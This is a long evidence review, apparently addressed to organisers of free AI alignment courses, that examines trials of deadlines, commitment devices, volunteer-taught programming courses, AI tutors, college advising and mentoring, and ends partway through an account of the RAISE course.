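The best-known evidence for the common belief that deadlines help has recently been discredited. *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) reported two main experiments. In one, 99 professionals wrote three short papers, either to evenly spaced deadlines or to deadlines they chose themselves. In the other, 60 students proofread three documents, each with 100 errors. One group had weekly deadlines, another set its own, and the third had only a final deadline after three weeks. The students with weekly deadlines supposedly made 136 corrections on average, compared with 71 for those with only the final deadline. Setting one's own deadlines supposedly helped too, though less.

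The journal retracted the paper on 2 September 2026 (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). Two days earlier, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson had published an analysis of the proofreading data, *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026). Of the 20 students with only a final deadline, 18 could be paired with another student who made exactly the same number of corrections on each of the three documents. In every pair, the two identification numbers were ten apart. Students who did well on one document were barely more likely to do well on the next, although the tasks were nearly identical. The supposed effect of weekly deadlines was also larger, relative to the variation between people, than the difference in height between men and women.

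Simonsohn and colleagues believe someone severely tampered with the data or made them up, and they reached a similar conclusion about the other experiment. Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, found their evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that neither the surviving records nor memory could resolve them. Neither experiment can now count as evidence that deadlines help.

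Hyndman and Bisin repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people at an American public university. They wrote new instructions because the originals were not available, and they doubled the pay to 20 cents per error and the fine to $2 per day late. Deadlines had no detectable effect on the number of errors found, days of delay or earnings. An almost identical experiment they ran a year earlier with 120 people gave virtually the same results.

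Deadlines may still have an effect. Hyndman and Bisin chose the size of their experiment to detect effects as big as those in the 2002 paper, and with about 40 people in each group they could easily have missed a smaller but useful one. The group with evenly spaced deadlines submitted 52 per cent of its tasks, the most of any group, but chance alone could easily produce differences of that size.

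Other trials are more discouraging. In an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham, which Hyndman and Bisin summarise, participants could earn $95 by studying for 75 hours in a particular place over five weeks. More than 60 per cent succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40 per cent did when they had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Anyone who missed one of these weekly targets lost the money.

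In an earlier experiment, the same two economists found no sign that deadlines increased the share of tasks that students completed (Bisin and Hyndman, 2014, *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*). In the version they published in 2020, students performed worse with deadlines. Bisin and Hyndman think participants left the work until just before the deadline and then found it harder than they had expected. This could well happen to someone new to alignment, who lacks the experience to judge whether an exercise on a language model's internals will take two hours or ten.

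People still want deadlines. In the replication, 93 per cent of those who could set their own deadlines chose binding ones for the first two tasks, although missing them would cost money. Wertenbroch separates this demand, which the replication supports, from whether deadlines work, and course organisers should too. Participants who ask for more deadlines in a feedback form are expressing a preference, and most people in these experiments had the same preference but got no measurable benefit from deadlines.

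These experiments differ greatly from an alignment course. The proofreaders corrected computer-generated nonsense for small payments, and nobody was waiting for their work. In a course that meets weekly, people who miss a deadline have to face others unprepared. None of these trials tested that kind of deadline.

### A limit on distracting websites

The best evidence for a commitment device in a free course comes from Patterson (2015), in *Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?*, a randomised trial in a nine-week Stanford statistics course. The course was free and open to anyone, with weekly deadlines for homework. Patterson recruited 657 learners, who all installed software that recorded how they spent their time on the computer, and divided them at random into four groups:

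| Group | What the software did | Estimated change in completion |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison (170 people) | Recorded and reported computer use | – |
| Commitment device (160) | Blocked distracting websites after a daily limit | +10.7 points |
| Reminder (166) | Showed a message after each half-hour on distracting websites | +1.1 points |
| Focused study (161) | Offered to block distracting websites when the learner opened the course | +1.4 points |

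Only the result for the commitment device was statistically significant. Learners in that group also submitted almost one more homework assignment on average and spent 5.5 more hours on the course, although the evidence for the extra hours is weaker. An increase of nearly 11 points is large, because only about 27 per cent of the comparison group finished. But in a group of 160 it amounts to about 17 people, and the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1 point to 20. *Can behavioral tools improve online student outcomes?* (Patterson, 2018), the journal version, gives the same main results.

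The device had each learner set a daily limit on distracting internet use in advance. Learners who passed their limit could unblock websites only one at a time, and had to give a reason for each. This design fits the theory of present bias, since it makes an immediate temptation a little harder to give in to. The records of computer use fit the theory less well. The average limit was 2.7 hours a day, and learners exceeded it only about four times during the course. They averaged about 0.9 hours a day of unproductive computer use, almost the same as the comparison group.

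So it is hard to see how the blocking itself could have produced such a large gain. Perhaps people who knew they had a limit took more care, or used the same amount of leisure time at better moments. The gain may also have come from the email that everyone in this group received at 6:45 each morning, giving their current limit and asking whether they wanted to change it. Patterson accepts that these emails may have helped people who tended to forget about the course. The on-screen reminders had no measurable effect, but they appeared when someone was already distracted, not at the start of the day. If the email produced most of the gain, an organiser could get that benefit without asking anyone to install tracking software.

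Installing the device was a serious obstacle. Only 18 per cent of the learners Patterson could have recruited took part, even though they were offered up to $12 in gift cards. They were an unusual group. About 85 per cent had finished university, two thirds intended to earn a certificate on time, and they were 68 per cent more likely than other learners in the course to hold a doctorate or medical degree. Random assignment makes the comparison between the four groups fair, but it can't show what the device would do for the 82 per cent who did not take part.

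Even among these volunteers, Patterson found the difference was greatest for those whose background and goals already predicted that they would do well. An alignment curriculum with a similar tool might therefore gain some finishers, mostly people who were close to finishing anyway. That could still help growth, especially as a daily email costs almost nothing. The values exercise is more relevant to widening who contributes, but its benefits appeared only in some courses and only for people who had already found the course and enrolled.

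## Stanford's free programming course: volunteer teachers and an AI tutor

Most free courses don't have tutors or discussion groups because they cost money. Code in Place, Stanford University's free programming course for beginners, relies on volunteer teachers. Two Stanford computer scientists, Chris Piech and Mehran Sahami, started it in spring 2020, when much of California was under shelter-in-place orders, and Stanford has run it most years since. It covers the first half of Stanford's introductory programming course.

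Piech, Malik and colleagues (2021) asked in *Code in Place* whether the number of people who want to teach programming and could do it well might be roughly proportional to the number who want to learn. If so, a course could grow without its groups getting bigger. The researchers also expected personal attention to make learners and teachers feel responsible to each other, which a website can't easily do.

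### Recruiting and training the teachers

In the first seven days, more than 1,000 people applied to teach the course (Sahami, 2021, *Scaling Introductory Programming Courses*). Applicants had to give advice on debugging a program and record a five-minute teaching demonstration. The course accepted 908 applicants as "section leaders". The Stanford Daily's *Code in Place makes CS accessible to thousands worldwide* lists engineers, high school teachers, entrepreneurs and former Stanford section leaders among them.

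The volunteer teachers received two and a half hours of live training: a half-hour introduction, an hour before their first class and an hour after it. The sessions were modelled on the classes they would teach, with groups of 20 led by a "teaching leader".

Each week, learners watch about three hours of recorded lectures and write programs on the course website. They also meet their section leader and about ten other learners by video for up to an hour. Everyone in a run follows the same timetable. The first run had five weeks of lessons, and later runs have lasted six.

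Admission is selective. About 50,000 people started the application, 20,000 completed it and 10,428 got a place. In its original call, Stanford Engineering asked adults to complete a one- to two-hour learning exercise, and told potential volunteers that "Every volunteer teacher means more students can join".

It is unclear whether teachers or learners are now in shorter supply. Piech says in Stanford Digital Education's *Foothill College and Stanford create online class on computer coding* that the course turns volunteers away because too few people want to learn to give every volunteer ten learners. Summify's *Stanford's Code in Place Info Session with Mehran Sahami* still describes places as limited by the number of volunteers. Either way, very many people know enough Python to help a beginner, so Piech and colleagues' guess about supply may not hold for a subject in which only a few thousand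 people work.

### Who takes part, and what they do next

By 2026 the course had taught more than 60,000 people with over 5,500 section leaders, according to Digibangla Tech News' *Free Python Course Applications Reopen*. Summify reports that it reached more than 150 countries. In the first run, 56 per cent of learners submitted all the programming assignments. Stanford Digital Education reports a more recent completion rate of 65 per cent but doesn't say which learners it counts, and Summify reports 50 to 60 per cent. In Harvard and MIT's courses, 3 to 6 per cent of those who opened a course passed it.

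The most detailed picture of the learners comes from the 2023 run, in which Nie, Chandak and colleagues ran an experiment with an AI tutor (*The GPT Surprise*, 2024). About 54 per cent of those still active after the first week were women, compared with about 24 per cent in MIT's online courses. The application form asks about demographics, so the organisers' choices about whom to admit may partly explain the difference.

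The course has done less to reach the poorest countries. Only 325 of the 8,762 people admitted in 2023 (3.7 per cent) lived in countries with a low HDI, about the same share as in Harvard and MIT's courses in 2017–18. These learners also left sooner. After one week, 55 per cent were still active, compared with 67 per cent of everyone admitted. Having a teacher and a small group evidently didn't remove whatever obstacles they faced.

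Less is known about what people do afterwards. Sahami mentions six learners from the first run who got full-time programming jobs and one who became a computer science teacher. The true numbers are probably higher, because these are only the cases people reported to the organisers. In a survey of a representative sample, 34 per cent said they would lead a section in future, which would be more than enough to staff another run. Teaching may also benefit the teachers. Piech cites a study in which students who tutored others scored about 30 points higher on a final exam than students who took a practice test instead.

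Some people also need a qualification. Foothill College, a community college in California, adapted the course and offers it for credit. By spring 2025 its class had 80 students, about three times as many as its earlier version, and many had enrolled at Foothill just to take it.

### How much of the completion rate is due to the groups?

The application probably explains much of the gap in completion rates between Code in Place and an ordinary free course. In 2020, 50,000 people started the application and 20,000 completed it. In a Harvard or MIT course, all 50,000 could have registered in a minute and would have counted towards the completion rate. If Code in Place had admitted all 20,000 and 56 per cent of them had finished, that would be 11,200 people, or 22 per cent of the 50,000.

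In Reich's nine Harvard courses, 5 per cent of registrants earned a certificate. So the application could account for about two thirds of the 51-point difference. The other 17 points would have to come from the small groups, the shared timetable, the lockdown and the different definition of finishing. The lockdown probably explains little of this, because later runs have reported similar rates. Even 17 points would be a good result compared with what planning prompts achieved, but this is a rough estimate, and it overstates the course's effect if the organisers admitted the more motivated half of the applicants.

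A proper test would randomly assign admitted learners to either a group or the website alone. Nobody appears to have published one. Since 2024, when Stanford Engineering described a self-guided version alongside the taught course, it has been possible to compare learners in the two versions. That comparison is weaker because people who choose to work alone may differ from those who want a group.

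In *TeachNow*, Malik, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested one-to-one help in addition to the weekly groups. A volunteer with twenty spare minutes presses a button, and the website offers help to a random learner who is working on an assignment. If the learner accepts within 30 seconds, the two meet by video with the learner's code in front of them. In a run with about 9,000 learners and 600 volunteers, 102 volunteers tried it, and 375 learners received help. When no learner accepted, most volunteers went offline, so the tool added volunteer time that the course would not otherwise have had.

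For two weeks, Malik and colleagues made only a random 35 per cent of learners eligible for offers of help. They compared each learner who accepted help with ineligible learners who were online at the same moment, on the same assignment and equally far through the course. A single session appeared to raise retention by almost 15 per cent.

This comparison is flawed because it sets learners who accepted an offer of help against learners who never received one. Over the whole course, about 36 per cent of learners who received an offer had a session. Suppose that, without help, 80 per cent of the learners who would accept an offer would stay in the course, and 60 per cent of the rest. About 67 per cent of all learners would then stay, and those who accepted help would look 13 points better than average even if the help did nothing. Malik and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think its effect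 could be small, since the two groups were similar before the session. But they had matched the groups on progress, so that similarity is not very reassuring. Comparing everyone eligible for an offer with everyone who was not would have avoided the problem.

There is better evidence that teaching quality matters. In another Code in Place trial, learners whose section leaders received automated feedback on their classes completed more of the optional assignments and were more satisfied than the comparison group, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. *Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (2026) reports a related result from Schoolhouse.world, a free site where volunteers, mostly high school students, teach groups of up to ten. Neither trial shows how learners would have done without a group.

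In Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Can a hugely popular college course lose its appeal*, Piech credits teachers who have recently taken the course and remember what confused them, and says "the secret isn't the small group". His explanation is plausible, but the 2020 volunteers also included professional engineers and schoolteachers, and the completion rate for the whole course can't show which of them taught best.

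### Offering learners GPT-4

Nie and colleagues ran their experiment in spring 2023 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model and now a very old one. Their results show how beginners reacted to that model at that time, and should not be used to judge current AI tutors.

Of the 5,831 learners still active after the first week, the researchers randomly chose 3,581 to get access to GPT-4 through the course website. An email told these learners about the tool, and an introductory page described its benefits and risks. The model's instructions discouraged it from giving out homework solutions. The other 2,250 got neither the email nor the tool. Soon afterwards, everyone could take an optional four-hour exam.

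Access to GPT-4 made learners less active. Of those offered it, 44.1 per cent took the exam, compared with 48.4 per cent of the others. They were also 4.6 percentage points less likely to complete the sixth week's homework. Both differences remained statistically significant after Nie and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The result surprised them because other new features they had advertised in the same way had made learners more active.

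Only 510 people, or 14.2 per cent of those with access, used GPT-4 before the exam, and their use of it can't explain the whole drop in exam participation. To do so, it would have had to lower their own participation by about 30 percentage points. Since 62.4 per cent of them took the exam, about 93 per cent would have had to take it without the tool, which is hard to believe. The email must have discouraged some people who never used GPT-4.

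Nie and colleagues suggest that it made learning to program seem less worthwhile. Almost half of the learners had said they wanted a programming job, and the drop was concentrated among people aged 23 to 39 and those with a little coding experience. Learners may also have distrusted AI, felt outclassed by it, or left to learn from ChatGPT directly. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

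Average exam scores hardly differed, at 87.0 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 86.1 per cent for those without. Nie and colleagues estimated a gain of 6.9 points for those who actually used it (90 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.1), but this was not significant after correction. The estimate also assumes that the offer of access could affect scores only through use of the tool, which is doubtful because the offer changed who took the exam. The paper's earlier title stated that GPT-4 increased users' exam performance, but the title of the 2025 conference version says only that it "may" do so.

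The result by country is too weak to support the hopes people have placed in it. Among learners from low-HDI countries, 42.3 per cent of those offered GPT-4 took the exam, compared with 27.5 per cent of those not offered it. That would be a large benefit for the people whom free courses tend to lose, but the comparison covers only 180 people and was far from significant after correction. Only 16 of the 111 with access used GPT-4, and the difference amounts to about 16 additional people taking the exam. The tool could explain that difference only if every one of those 16 users took the exam because of it. Chance is a more likely explanation, or possibly the encouragement of a personal email.

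### Trials of newer AI tutors

Results since then depend heavily on what the AI does when a learner asks for help. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging large trial, which involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in subjects such as statistics, machine learning and decision analysis. University teachers designed AI tools for their own classes, including tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers, simulated clients, and unlimited practice problems. Li and colleagues randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would wait a term.

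The researchers measured learning with supervised exams in which students could not use AI. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 when they compared students. A gain of 0.26 would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, but the true gain for classes could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to half a standard deviation. They found no detectable change in attendance, homework completion or their other measures of engagement.

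Unlike someone studying alone with a general chatbot, these students had fees, grades and a degree to keep them going, and a teacher who had chosen the tool for their class. Li and colleagues contrast their result with worse outcomes in earlier studies of generic chatbots and centrally designed tools, including another randomised university trial from 2026.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied a situation closer to that of a person alone with a chatbot. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three short experiments. Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the problems and solutions, so they could get an answer just by asking. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. The table shows the results on those three problems.

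| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeat | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The repeat of the fractions experiment is more trustworthy than the original. In the original, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few practice problems. This removed weak participants from the comparison group, but similar people stayed in the AI group because the AI gave them answers. In the repeat, they screened people with a test beforehand. The difference in problems solved was smaller but still significant, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

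Most of the harm was among the 61 per cent of AI users in the repeat experiment who said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the kind of person who asks for hints may do better anyway. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and participants had little reason to care about fractions. Still, a beginner with free coding exercises and a chatbot that will solve them faces the same temptation to ask for answers for months.

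Improvements during practice do not always last either. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a trial by Pankiewicz and Baker in which 248 programming students got explanations of their errors from GPT-4o, with no significant difference in later test scores. It also describes a trial by Zhou and colleagues in which learners with AI feedback took fewer breaks and spent less time stuck, but almost all the benefits disappeared when the feedback stopped. A tutor that is always available might keep someone working even if its effects don't last. Lasting effects would matter more for research skill, where a person has to notice mistakes that no tutor has pointed out.

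The strongest short-term result comes from a two-week trial with 194 undergraduates in a Harvard physics class in 2023. *A Harvard AI tutor beat the live class* (2026) reports that students learned more in less time from a specially built AI tutor than from an expert-taught class. Two weeks is too short to test persistence. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider research in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* and also found that AI tutors can improve learning under some conditions, but that few studies check whether the gains last or carry over to new problems.

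These trials provide almost no evidence that an AI tutor keeps adults in a free course until the end. The closest result comes from a short study in British schools, which is much easier to stay in than a course taken alone at home. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils who revised with an AI platform scored higher than those who revised as usual, and fewer of them missed the final test (28 per cent, compared with 33 per cent).

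It is also unclear who benefits most. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025), a randomised study of online training for tutors, reports a benefit that depends on learners choosing to use the feedback. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a trial with adult students of Python and game theory, links the advantage of students from some backgrounds to how they studied. If confident learners use AI tutors more and better, offering everyone the same tutor could widen the gap between them and other learners.

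Piech, who has built AI teaching tools, says that in a trial he worked on, human tutors "blow the AI out of the water", but Stanford Digital Education, which quotes him, gives no figures. A course can also combine the two. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 British pupils in which human tutors checked an AI's messages before sending them. These pupils solved 66 per cent of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61 per cent for those with human tutors alone. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) gave AI suggestions to human tutors who taught about 1,000 schoolchildren from underserved communities. The share who mastered a topic rose by 4 percentage points overall and by 9 among pupils of the lower-rated tutors. These results make the approach worth testing with volunteers who have had two and a half hours of training.

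## Trials of advising and mentoring in New York and Poland

No randomised trial has compared Code in Place's learners with similar people who had no teacher. But researchers have run randomised trials of two other forms of personal support for groups that colleges and employers tend to lose: advising for low-income college students in the United States, and mentoring for women in Poland who wanted technology jobs.

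### What New York offered its students

The City University of New York (CUNY) started Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP) in 2007. It serves students at community colleges, which offer two-year associate degrees. Only about 15 per cent of American students who need remedial courses when they enter a two-year college earn any qualification within three years.

ASAP students must attend full time, and staff urge them to take remedial courses early and graduate within three years. Each student has an adviser, a careers specialist and tutors who work only for the programme. Students can take some classes together, and most attend a seminar on goals and study skills. The programme pays any tuition that financial aid doesn't cover and provides textbooks. Students who keep up with services such as advising and tutoring also get a monthly public transport pass, which was worth $112 by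 the end of the trial.

*Doubling Graduation Rates* (Scrivener, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) compared ASAP with what the same colleges normally provided. An ASAP adviser had 60 to 80 students, while an ordinary adviser had between 600 and 1,500. In their first year, ASAP students met an adviser 38 times and a tutor 24 times on average, while other students met an adviser 6 times and a tutor 7 times. ASAP did not change how the colleges taught their remedial courses.

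### More graduates, at a price

MDRC, a non-profit research organisation, ran the trial at three CUNY colleges in 2010. It covered 896 low-income students who needed one or two remedial courses and were willing to study full time. MDRC offered ASAP to 451 of them, chosen at random, and the other 445 had the usual services. After three years, 40 per cent of the ASAP group had a degree, compared with 22 per cent of the others. The next-largest gain that MDRC had found for any community-college reform was 4 points.

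ASAP cost about $16,300 more per student over the three years, an increase of 63 per cent. But so many more students graduated that the total cost of college divided by the number of graduates was still lower, at roughly $105,000 compared with $119,000. The extra spending came to about $89,000 for each additional degree.

The cost results are less favorable in later follow-ups, because students in the comparison group kept graduating. The table includes results from a replication at three Ohio colleges.

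| Trial | Years since the start | Had a degree, offered the programme | Had a degree, usual services |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 | 40% | 22% |
| New York | 6 | 51% | 40% |
| New York | 14 | 58% | 50% |
| Ohio | 3 | 35% | 19% |
| Ohio | 8 | 46% | 31% |

*From Degrees to Dollars* (Hill, Sommo and Warner, 2023) gives the six-year figures for New York, and *The 14-Year Effects of CUNY ASAP on Educational and Labor Market Outcomes* (Weiss, Hill and colleagues, August 2026) gives the latest. The gap in degrees between the ASAP group and the comparison group has shrunk from 18 percentage points to 8, so more than half of the early gain came from students who would have graduated eventually without ASAP. MDRC's *An Eight-Year Cost Analysis from a Randomized Controlled Trial* found that by the eighth year each degree cost $9,162 more in the ASAP group than in the comparison group, and that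 the program's net cost was $13,838 per student. Dividing that net cost by the 14-year gap in degrees gives about $180,000 for each person who would otherwise still have no degree. Graduating years earlier also has value, but the early claim that ASAP lowered the cost per degree no longer holds.

Ohio's results have held up better. Hill, Warner and Sommo (2025), in *From Learning to Earning*, followed 1,501 students, almost half of whom were aged 24 or over, had children, worked full time or had no ordinary high school diploma. The gap in degrees has stayed at around 15 points for five years, which suggests that most of the extra graduates would never have finished without the programme. Ohio also spent less, at $8,030 per student over three years (Straight Talk on Evidence, 2020), compared with about $14,000 for the services in New York. The Ohio colleges gave out $50 gift cards for petrol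 and groceries instead of transport passes, according to MDRC's *Ohio Programs Based on CUNY’s Accelerated Study in Associate Programs*.

PBS reports that CUNY also cut its own extra spending from $6,000 to $3,400 per student per year as ASAP grew. Advisers took on up to 150 students each, still far fewer than ordinary advisers have. In another randomised trial, a version for bachelor's students raised the share who graduated within five years from 57 to nearly 69 per cent, at about $4,000 per student per year (summarised in the Center on Poverty and Social Policy's *Net Benefits of Raising Bachelor Degree Completion*, 2024). The evidence that intensive support helps people finish is therefore very good, and much stronger than any evidence for planning prompts without staff.

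### Did the extra degrees lead to anything?

Earnings are these trials' nearest equivalent to whether people who finish an alignment course go on to contribute. In Ohio, students offered the programme earned $3,337 (14 per cent) more in the eighth year. In New York, Weiss and colleagues found no detectable effect on annual earnings.

In *More degrees but not higher earnings*, Barshay (2026) calls the New York result a puzzle and discusses possible explanations. In 2010 ASAP excluded nursing and some other well-paid fields, and many of the additional degrees were in the liberal arts. Some students who left without a degree may have started work sooner and been promoted. The earnings data also count anyone working outside New York State as earning nothing, though one of the researchers, Michael Weiss, doesn't expect better data to change the result much.

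The New York result is weak evidence that the degrees were worthless. The Community College Research Center at Columbia University (CCRC, 2026) found that people whose highest qualification was a CUNY associate degree earned about $9,700 a year more than those who didn't complete one. Part of that difference is probably a selection effect. Even if the degree caused all of it, 8 more graduates per 100 students would raise average earnings by only about $750 a year, or 2 per cent. A trial with 896 people has almost no chance of detecting such a small increase.

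By the same reasoning, the Ohio gain is surprisingly large, at about $22,000 a year per additional graduate. More of the Ohio students went on to bachelor's degrees (17.6 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent), which explains part of the gain. Better careers advice or luck could explain the rest. According to Arnold Ventures' *Statement on MDRC Study of CUNY Accelerated Study in Associate Programs (ASAP)* (2026), ASAP has since put more emphasis on careers advice and on degrees with value in the labour market.

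An alignment course would have a worse version of the same measurement problem. Even if its organisers doubled the completion rate, they could still need thousands of participants to find out whether more of them became researchers.

### Which part worked?

The New York trial can't separate the effect of advising from that of financial help, because everyone in the ASAP group was offered both. If advising alone added 10 percentage points to the graduation rate, financial help alone added 8, and the effects were additive, offering both would add 18. But the total could also be 18 if the two worked only in combination, for example because students needed both the money to study full time and an adviser who noticed when they were struggling. Distinguishing these cases would require assigning some students to advising only, some to money only, some to both and some to neither. Splitting the trial's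 896 students four ways would have left about 224 in each group, too few to detect any but large differences.

Scrivener and colleagues say they don't know which components were responsible. They suspect that the full-time requirement mattered because ASAP also gave students the means to meet it, and that the transport pass got students to attend their meetings. Tuition help probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since only 3 to 11 per cent of students received it in any semester. Ohio's lower spending suggests that colleges can trim the programme without losing much, but the two trials involved different students in different places.

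An organiser with little money might copy ASAP's full-time requirement and leave out the advisers, but these results give no reason to expect that she would get even half the benefit. The requirement also excludes people who cannot study full time. Scrivener and colleagues warn that the effects could be different for low-income parents, for example.

### Two lotteries in Poland

Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women move into technology, had far more applicants than places in two of its programmes. This allowed Athey and Palikot (2022), in *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women*, to run an experiment on each programme, with places assigned at random. Applicants were supposed to have some technical skill already but no technology job.

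In the first programme, Mentoring, an experienced woman in the industry meets one participant every week for four months without pay. For the experiment, each of 151 mentors named the two applicants she most wanted to work with, and the researchers chose one at random.

Athey and Palikot designed the second programme, Challenges, to run without individual mentors. Participants complete six assignments, one every two weeks, in either app design or front-end programming (building the part of a website that users see). Staff from technology companies set the assignments, which add up to a finished project that participants can show to employers. The researchers gave places to 200 of 425 applicants at random, then used LinkedIn profiles to find out who had a technology job.

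| | Mentoring | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared (place / no place) | 151 / 147 | 166 / 218 |
| Technology job after 12 months, no place | 46% | 27% |
| Technology job after 12 months, place | 61% | 38% |
| Gain after 12 months | 15.3 points | 11.3 points |
| Gain after 4 months | 15.3 points | 8.9 points |
| Cost | Volunteer mentors' time | About $15 per person |

Neither gain had faded after a year, and nobody has yet reported later results. The true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 26 points for Mentoring and from 2 to 21 for Challenges. Four women chosen for Mentoring found technology jobs before it began, and their places went to the other women in their pairs. When Athey and Palikot restricted the comparison to intact pairs, the gain was 11.9 points and narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The Challenges estimate is, if anything, too low, because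 Athey and Palikot left out 17 women who had won a place but found a technology job before Challenges began, while keeping everyone in the comparison group.

The 4-point difference between the two gains doesn't show that a mentor helps more than a portfolio, because it is well within what chance would produce. The two programmes also recruited separately, and Mentoring's participants had stronger prospects to begin with because mentors had picked them.

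A comparison without a lottery can be misleading because mentors choose whom to pick. Of the mentored women, 61 per cent found technology jobs, compared with 29 per cent of the applicants whom no mentor picked. Treating that 32-point difference as the gain from mentoring would overstate the real gain by a factor of about two. A fellowship makes the same error when it compares its alumni with the applicants it rejected.

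Picking the strongest applicants did not look like the best use of places either. Athey and Palikot estimated how much sooner participants would find a technology job if Dare IT chose them in different ways. Those with the best prospects would find one 2.3 months sooner on average, compared with 2.2 months for participants chosen at random. The estimate was 3.3 months for participants the mentors chose and 3.6 months for those a model predicted would benefit most. These are model estimates, so they deserve less trust than the lottery results.

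### What mentors did, and what a portfolio can do instead

Mentors said they mainly helped participants network, by introducing them to hiring managers and teaching them to use their contacts. Consistent with this, mentored women ended up with about 53 more LinkedIn connections than the comparison group, while Challenges had no detectable effect on connections. Mentoring also made women less likely to take a job outside technology, so about half of its effect seems to come from women holding out for the job they wanted.

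The benefit went mostly to women whose mentors had management experience. Their chance of getting a technology job rose by 26 percentage points, while women with other mentors gained almost nothing. First-time mentors did about as well as those who had mentored before, which suggests that a mentor's standing in the industry matters more than practice at mentoring. If so, a programme can't easily expand by recruiting junior mentors.

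Mothers seemed to gain the most, with 59 per cent of those mentored finding technology jobs, compared with 24 per cent of those without a place. That would be a striking case of widening participation, but the comparison group included only about 38 mothers, about nine of whom found such jobs.

Challenges helped a different group, women with less than five years of work experience, who gained 28 points. Those with more experience gained nothing. Before designing the programme, Athey and Palikot interviewed hiring managers at twelve Polish technology firms. The managers were sceptical of generic online certificates and thought female applicants lacked practical experience. A finished app gives a manager something to judge, which probably helps most when an applicant has few past jobs to point to.

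Producing visible work may therefore do part of what a mentor does, because an employer can check a portfolio instead of relying on a mentor's recommendation. For someone studying alignment alone, the closest equivalent to a portfolio would be repeating a published experiment and posting the code and results, which is more persuasive than saying they have finished a reading list.

But the women in Challenges had deadlines and support. Their work was due every second Thursday, and the next day an expert reviewed some of the submissions and pointed out common mistakes. They could also join a team, ask questions in a busy online forum and get advice from a recruitment specialist on presenting their project. Like ASAP, the programme combined several kinds of support, so the trial can't separate the effect of the portfolio from that of the rest. At $15 per person, a full group of 300 would cost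 only $4,500, so the figure probably leaves out much of the experts' time. Even with this support, 22 per cent of participants submitted nothing.

### From technology jobs to research posts

Poland's technology sector employed 250,000 people in 2021 and was short of workers. The two programmes together put roughly 40 additional women into technology jobs, too few to noticeably affect anyone else's chances. Alignment research is far smaller, with perhaps 500 to 1,500 full-time researchers. If funding, not the supply of applicants, determines the number of posts, a mentored applicant who gets one takes it from somebody else. A trial that assigned mentoring by lottery would then still show a large benefit for the people mentored, even though the field had not grown. The range of people working in the field could still have widened.

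The low odds of getting a research post also reduce the likely benefit. More than a quarter of the women in the Challenges comparison group found technology jobs without help, and the programme raised that share by about two fifths. If 2 per cent of the people who finish an alignment course would become researchers anyway, the same proportional increase would raise that to 2.8 per cent, or 8 more researchers per 1,000 people.

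A more basic difference is skill. The Polish applicants could already design an app or program a web page, at least by their own account, but many lacked proof or contacts. Someone who has worked through a free alignment curriculum may still lack research skill, and a portfolio would only show that. Feedback would help, but it is harder to get in alignment research. Many professionals can review an app design assignment against its brief and established good practice, whereas few people can judge an alignment experiment, and they are also in demand as mentors.

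Athey and Palikot cite earlier studies of research careers, including a randomised trial among female assistant professors of economics, that link mentoring to more publications and grants and higher rates of tenure for women. Those women already had academic posts, so the studies support mentoring as a way to help people stay and do well in research, but don't show whether it can bring in people from outside.

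## Two free alignment courses: RAISE and BlueDot

Before 2020, beginners had no real course on alignment. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, or to talk to a researcher. But beginners can't tell from a long list of posts which ones matter, and many people are too shy to ask an expert basic questions. RAISE and BlueDot Impact tried to do better. RAISE closed in 2019 after about two years. BlueDot, which grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, has taught more than 10,000 people.

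### Two years of writing lessons

RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence) was meant to be an online course with diplomas. Its founder, a bachelor's student in the Netherlands with 10 to 15 hours a week to spare, kept meeting clever people who wanted to do alignment research but couldn't find good teaching. More than 80 people volunteered to help write the lessons. Most did not show up consistently, according to the founder's *RAISE post-mortem*, and the project gradually switched to paying its writers.

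Donations covered about one full-time worker on a low wage, and RAISE never had enough money to last more than two months. The founder spent nearly all their time on fundraising and administration, leaving little to review what the others wrote. After a year the team moved into the EA Hotel, which gave subsidised lodging to people working on charitable projects. The team grew to about four full-time staff and soon had a first version of the course.

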